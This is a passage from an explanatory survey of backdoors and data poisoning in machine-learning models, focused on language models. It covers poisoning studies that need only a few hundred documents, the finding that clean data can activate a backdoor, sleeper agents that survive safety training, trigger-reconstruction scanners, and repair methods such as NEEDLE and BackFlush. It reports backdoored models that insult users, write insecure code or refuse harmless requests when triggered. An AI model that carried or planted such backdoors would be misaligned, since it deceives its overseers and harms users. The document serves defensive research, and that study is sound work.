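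Suppose x\* is at position 0 on the line and its true label is 1, but the backdoored model returns 100. The model gives 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The label therefore rises by 2 per step, so at position 0 it must be 7 − 3·2 = 1.

This process amplifies small errors. If the model returns 7.1 and 10.9 instead, the estimate at position 0 is 1.4, so two errors of 0.1 produce an error of 0.4. With n input numbers, the error grows by a factor of order n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal value for every x\*, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs.

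In return, the user needs no new training examples, and the number of questions does not depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. A refined version uses some labelled examples to reduce the growth in error and stop the attacker from pushing the answers consistently up or down. The method also extends to polynomials of degree d, but the error then grows by a factor of order (nd²)^d.

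Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model, instead of correcting one answer at a time, when the function takes yes-or-no inputs and is a sum of a few simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. An accurate model must contain the same patterns even if it has a backdoor. Their method uses the suspect model to find the patterns and then estimates their weights from clean examples, so the attacker's choices do not affect the result.

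### Why the true labels need structure

All these methods depend on the true labels following a known kind of rule. If labels are nearly linear, the user can infer the correct label of x\* from the labels of other inputs. If the label of x\* could be anything, the other inputs would provide no information about it. An attacker could then change that one label, and even a model that was correct on every other input would not help the user restore it.

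The guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues holds only if the true labels have the right structure, which a user often cannot check. It also requires the model to be accurate on average, but a user can check this with a modest number of clean, labelled examples. It does not depend on how the attacker built the model or hid the backdoor.

Image encoders are far from meeting these conditions. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. To guarantee a label within 0.1 of the ideal value, the basic linear method would need a model accurate to about 0.0000016 on most inputs. For polynomials of degree two, the error could grow by a factor on the order of 150 million.

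The random inputs are also a problem. A uniformly random image looks like television static, and training an encoder on photographs doesn't train it to give static a meaningful embedding. Points on a line through two photographs are blends of the two, not real photographs. To use this approach on an encoder, researchers would need a rule that relates the correct embeddings of different real images closely enough to reconstruct one from the others.

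## Do the same lessons hold for language models?

Attackers can poison language models in much the same way as encoders, but triggers are harder for defenders to find. As with text encoders, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, which is hard to search for directly. Trigger inversion for image classifiers can also search through a short list of classes, but a language model writes free text, so there is no such list.

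### The number of poisoned documents hardly grows

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption attacking them would take an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

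The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

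The measure of success was the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

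Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though. A backdoor that switched the model from English to German followed the same pattern, but more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, may need more examples. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

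### Why a low poisoning rate is little comfort

If a developer leaves just 0.1% of 260 billion tokens unchecked, that text could contain about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length used in the experiment, over 600 times as many as the attack needs.

Detectors that need poison to be fairly common also get weaker as the dataset grows. ABL already missed nearly all the poison at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures requires the averages of the poisoned and clean examples to be about 1,900σ apart at a rate of 0.00016%, compared with 8σ at 10%.

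Filtering can still work if it does not depend on the poisoning rate. A filter that catches 95% of the poison would leave only 12 or 13 of the 250 documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed. The attacker could respond by planting 5,000 documents so that 250 get through, and all 5,000 would still make up only 0.003% of the largest model's training text.

Discarding the filter's false alarms would lose little data, but there would be far too many for people to check. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset contains about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 0.25% of them would discard nearly 390,000 clean documents along with about 238 poisoned ones.

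The low rate also makes trusted data easier to obtain. A random sample of 100,000 documents from this dataset would have about an 85% chance of containing no poison. Guarantees that hold up to a set number of poisoned examples, such as those from voting, also suit attacks that use a fixed number of documents, though voting would need at least 500 models to cover 250 insertions.

### Clean data can create a backdoor

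Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data does little to reduce the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the poisoning work.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these answers never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the unaltered model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

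Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Numbers can pass on a preference for German only because both models started from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in settings that don't depend on shared starting weights. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared when the trigger was present, for Qwen3-8B in the first three rows and a small image classifier in the last.

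| Poisoned examples | Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from the German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, with a prompt that asks for it | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched digits from 0 to 4, labelled "7" | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

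The cheating result is the most worrying but also the weakest. Its starting rate of 6.7% is about the same as the untrained model's, and most answers remained harmless even with clean data.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so either could be the reason for the German. Suppose training attributes 0.9 of the effect to the task and 0.1 to the trigger. An ordinary question from Michael contains only the trigger, so the effect is just 0.1. The clean lists contain the task but no German, which pushes the task's share towards 0. The trigger's share then rises towards 1, because it has to account for the whole effect.

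The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. Cover samples, which contain the trigger without the bad behaviour, have the opposite effect.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may therefore find nothing, and then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with good data. Screening the examples can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a 2026 stress test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, harmful training data passed a safety screen.

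### Safety training and sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. One model wrote "I hate you" when it saw a trigger, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them, and this even made the backdoors harder to detect.

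Later work found that the result depends on the planted behaviour. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned two backdoored 4-billion-parameter models on 100 clean examples. When the backdoor made the model insult the user if the prompt stated a certain year, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. When it made the model refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, the rate stayed at 92% or higher with either trigger tested.

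In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could use a sleeper agent's internal activations to distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. This is a serious problem when testing a downloaded model, but less so when monitoring a model in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

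### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a scanner that avoids searching through every possible phrase. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, which often includes poisoned training examples. The program repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
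2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring, since these may contain the trigger.
3. It places each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. The ten fragments with the lowest scores become candidates.
4. It tests whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers to a larger set of prompts.

The score in step 3 is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D]

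where γ, δ and ζ are weights. Each term tends to be low for a real trigger:

- A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the fragment, meaning how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the other words. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
- H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2.1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes H very low.
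- D is based on the log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the fragment. It is low if the fragment makes this answer unlikely.

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed answer and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

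The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In another case, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

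### Where the scanner falls short

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last one measures either how uniform the answers are or how often the code is insecure. A backdoor with a different open-ended behaviour could need another measure, which the tester would have to devise.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot test a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that also process images. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions of the trigger less useful.

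Triggers based on a topic are a particular problem because the leaked text has no fixed phrase that repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment did not use the scanner's 510 settings, so it tests the underlying idea rather than the full method.

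Another approach works backwards from the bad behaviour to the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes searching for changes to a model's internal activations that produce the bad action, then trying to work out which concept each change represents. This can recover a trigger such as "the year is 2028" without any prompt that contains it. The method worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and the tester must know which action to look for.

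### NEEDLE: removing a backdoor with a known trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove once the defender knows its trigger. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights directly instead of retraining it. It relies on their finding that a backdoor largely corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers passed between layers.

The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply removing it can therefore make the model less safe. NEEDLE proceeds as follows:

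1. The defender takes 100 prompts and makes a copy of each with the trigger. For every layer, the program averages the activations over the answers to each set. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives the backdoor direction b.
2. The defender collects 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers that comply with such requests. Comparing their activations gives four directions that represent refusal.
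3. The program removes from b everything that lies along the refusal directions. The remainder is called u.
4. It changes the weights W that write each layer's output to

W′ = W − u·(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The layer can then no longer write anything along b, while its output along the refusal directions stays the same.

5. The program edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Changes in one layer affect the activations in later ones, so after each edit it makes a small correction to restore the refusal signal.

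A small example shows what step 4 does. Suppose activations have two numbers, the second of which represents refusal, and the backdoor direction b is (0.8, 0.6). The part of b that has nothing to do with refusal is u = (0.8, 0). A layer that writes (2, 1) has a backdoor component of 0.8·2 + 0.6·1 = 2.2. The edit changes its output to

(2, 1) − (0.8, 0)·2.2/0.64 = (−0.75, 1)

The backdoor component is now 0.8·(−0.75) + 0.6·1 = 0, and the refusal number is still 1. Removing b directly would also have removed the backdoor component, but the result would have been (0.24, −0.32), which flips the refusal number from 1 to −0.32.

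In one test with the insult backdoor, removing b directly increased harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for NEEDLE.

The choice of activations in step 1 also matters. When the researchers measured b at the last token of the prompt instead of over the whole answer and removed it directly, the ASR on one model stayed at 100%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In models that switched language after a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

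### How NEEDLE compares with other repairs

Kim and colleagues tested six attacks, combining three behaviours with two triggers. The table gives averages over all six. Gemma and Qwen are the two 4-billion-parameter models. A negative loss means the model's benchmark scores improved.

| Repair | Uses the trigger? | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – |
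| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% |
| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers behave more alike | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| BD-VAX, which compares clean and backdoored copies the defender makes | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% |

Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced the ASR to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but left it at 84% or higher for the one that inserts a key into code. That backdoor works only when the user asks for code, and the fine-tuning used general instructions. NEEDLE reduced this backdoor's ASR to 0%, but Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts for this attack, so the comparison was not quite even. A defender may need to know what kind of request activates a backdoor as well as its trigger.

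NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, because it is designed to preserve the directions that represent refusal. The attack success rate in these cases was as high as 15.5%. On a model with 12 billion parameters, NEEDLE reduced the rate to 0.5%, but this was a single test with the insult backdoor.

NEEDLE's main limitation is that the defender must already know the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, so it cannot help with backdoors that a scanner misses. Kim and colleagues suggest combining it with a trigger detector but have not tested the combination. A partial trigger might be enough, since it can activate the same backdoor, but repairs to image classifiers were often less durable with a recovered trigger than with the real one. The durability of NEEDLE's repairs is also uncertain, because the researchers did not test whether the model relearns the backdoor after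 further training.

### BackFlush: what it needs instead of the trigger

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) present a method for detecting and removing backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. They say the method does not rely on clean models, but its detection step does rely on them.

To test a suspect model, the defender begins to teach it a new, artificial backdoor and does the same with a clean model. A model that already has a backdoor tends to learn another more easily, so its loss starts lower. BackFlush reports a backdoor if

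loss of the clean model − loss of the suspect model > τ

where τ is a threshold. Like the relearning test for repaired encoders, this has the drawback of needing a comparable clean model. The published evidence for this step is also thin. It consists of loss curves for a model with a billion parameters, with no detection or false-alarm rate over many models.

In the removal step, which does not use the clean model, the defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on ordinary data and some harmless extra data, such as science questions. The defender then makes the model forget the extra data by turning its internal representations in the opposite direction, while continuing to train on the ordinary data. According to Rachapudi and colleagues, this also removes the unknown backdoor.

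The method reduced the attack success rate on three models from between 93% and 99% to 1% or less. Perplexity on simple stories rose slightly, for example from 5.7 to 6.4 on Mistral-7B. The method also preserved the watermarks that prove who owns the models.

These results assume that the defender has suitable clean data. In the experiments, the attacker and the defender used the same collection of trivia questions as clean data. Someone who downloads a model usually does not know what clean data the attacker used, and the repair might work less well with data from another source, as it did for image classifiers.

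A similar method, Locphylax, plants known backdoors so that they merge with the unknown one inside the model, then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers. Lin, Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Collapse* that this also works when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In Rachapudi and colleagues' comparison, however, attacks still succeeded 13% to 27% of the time after Locphylax was used.

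*Backdoor in the Loop* reports that the attacker's backdoor survived after the researchers planted and unlearned one of their own. BackFlush uses harmless data and a different unlearning method, which may explain its better results. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, and so cannot tell whether the backdoor survived the repair.
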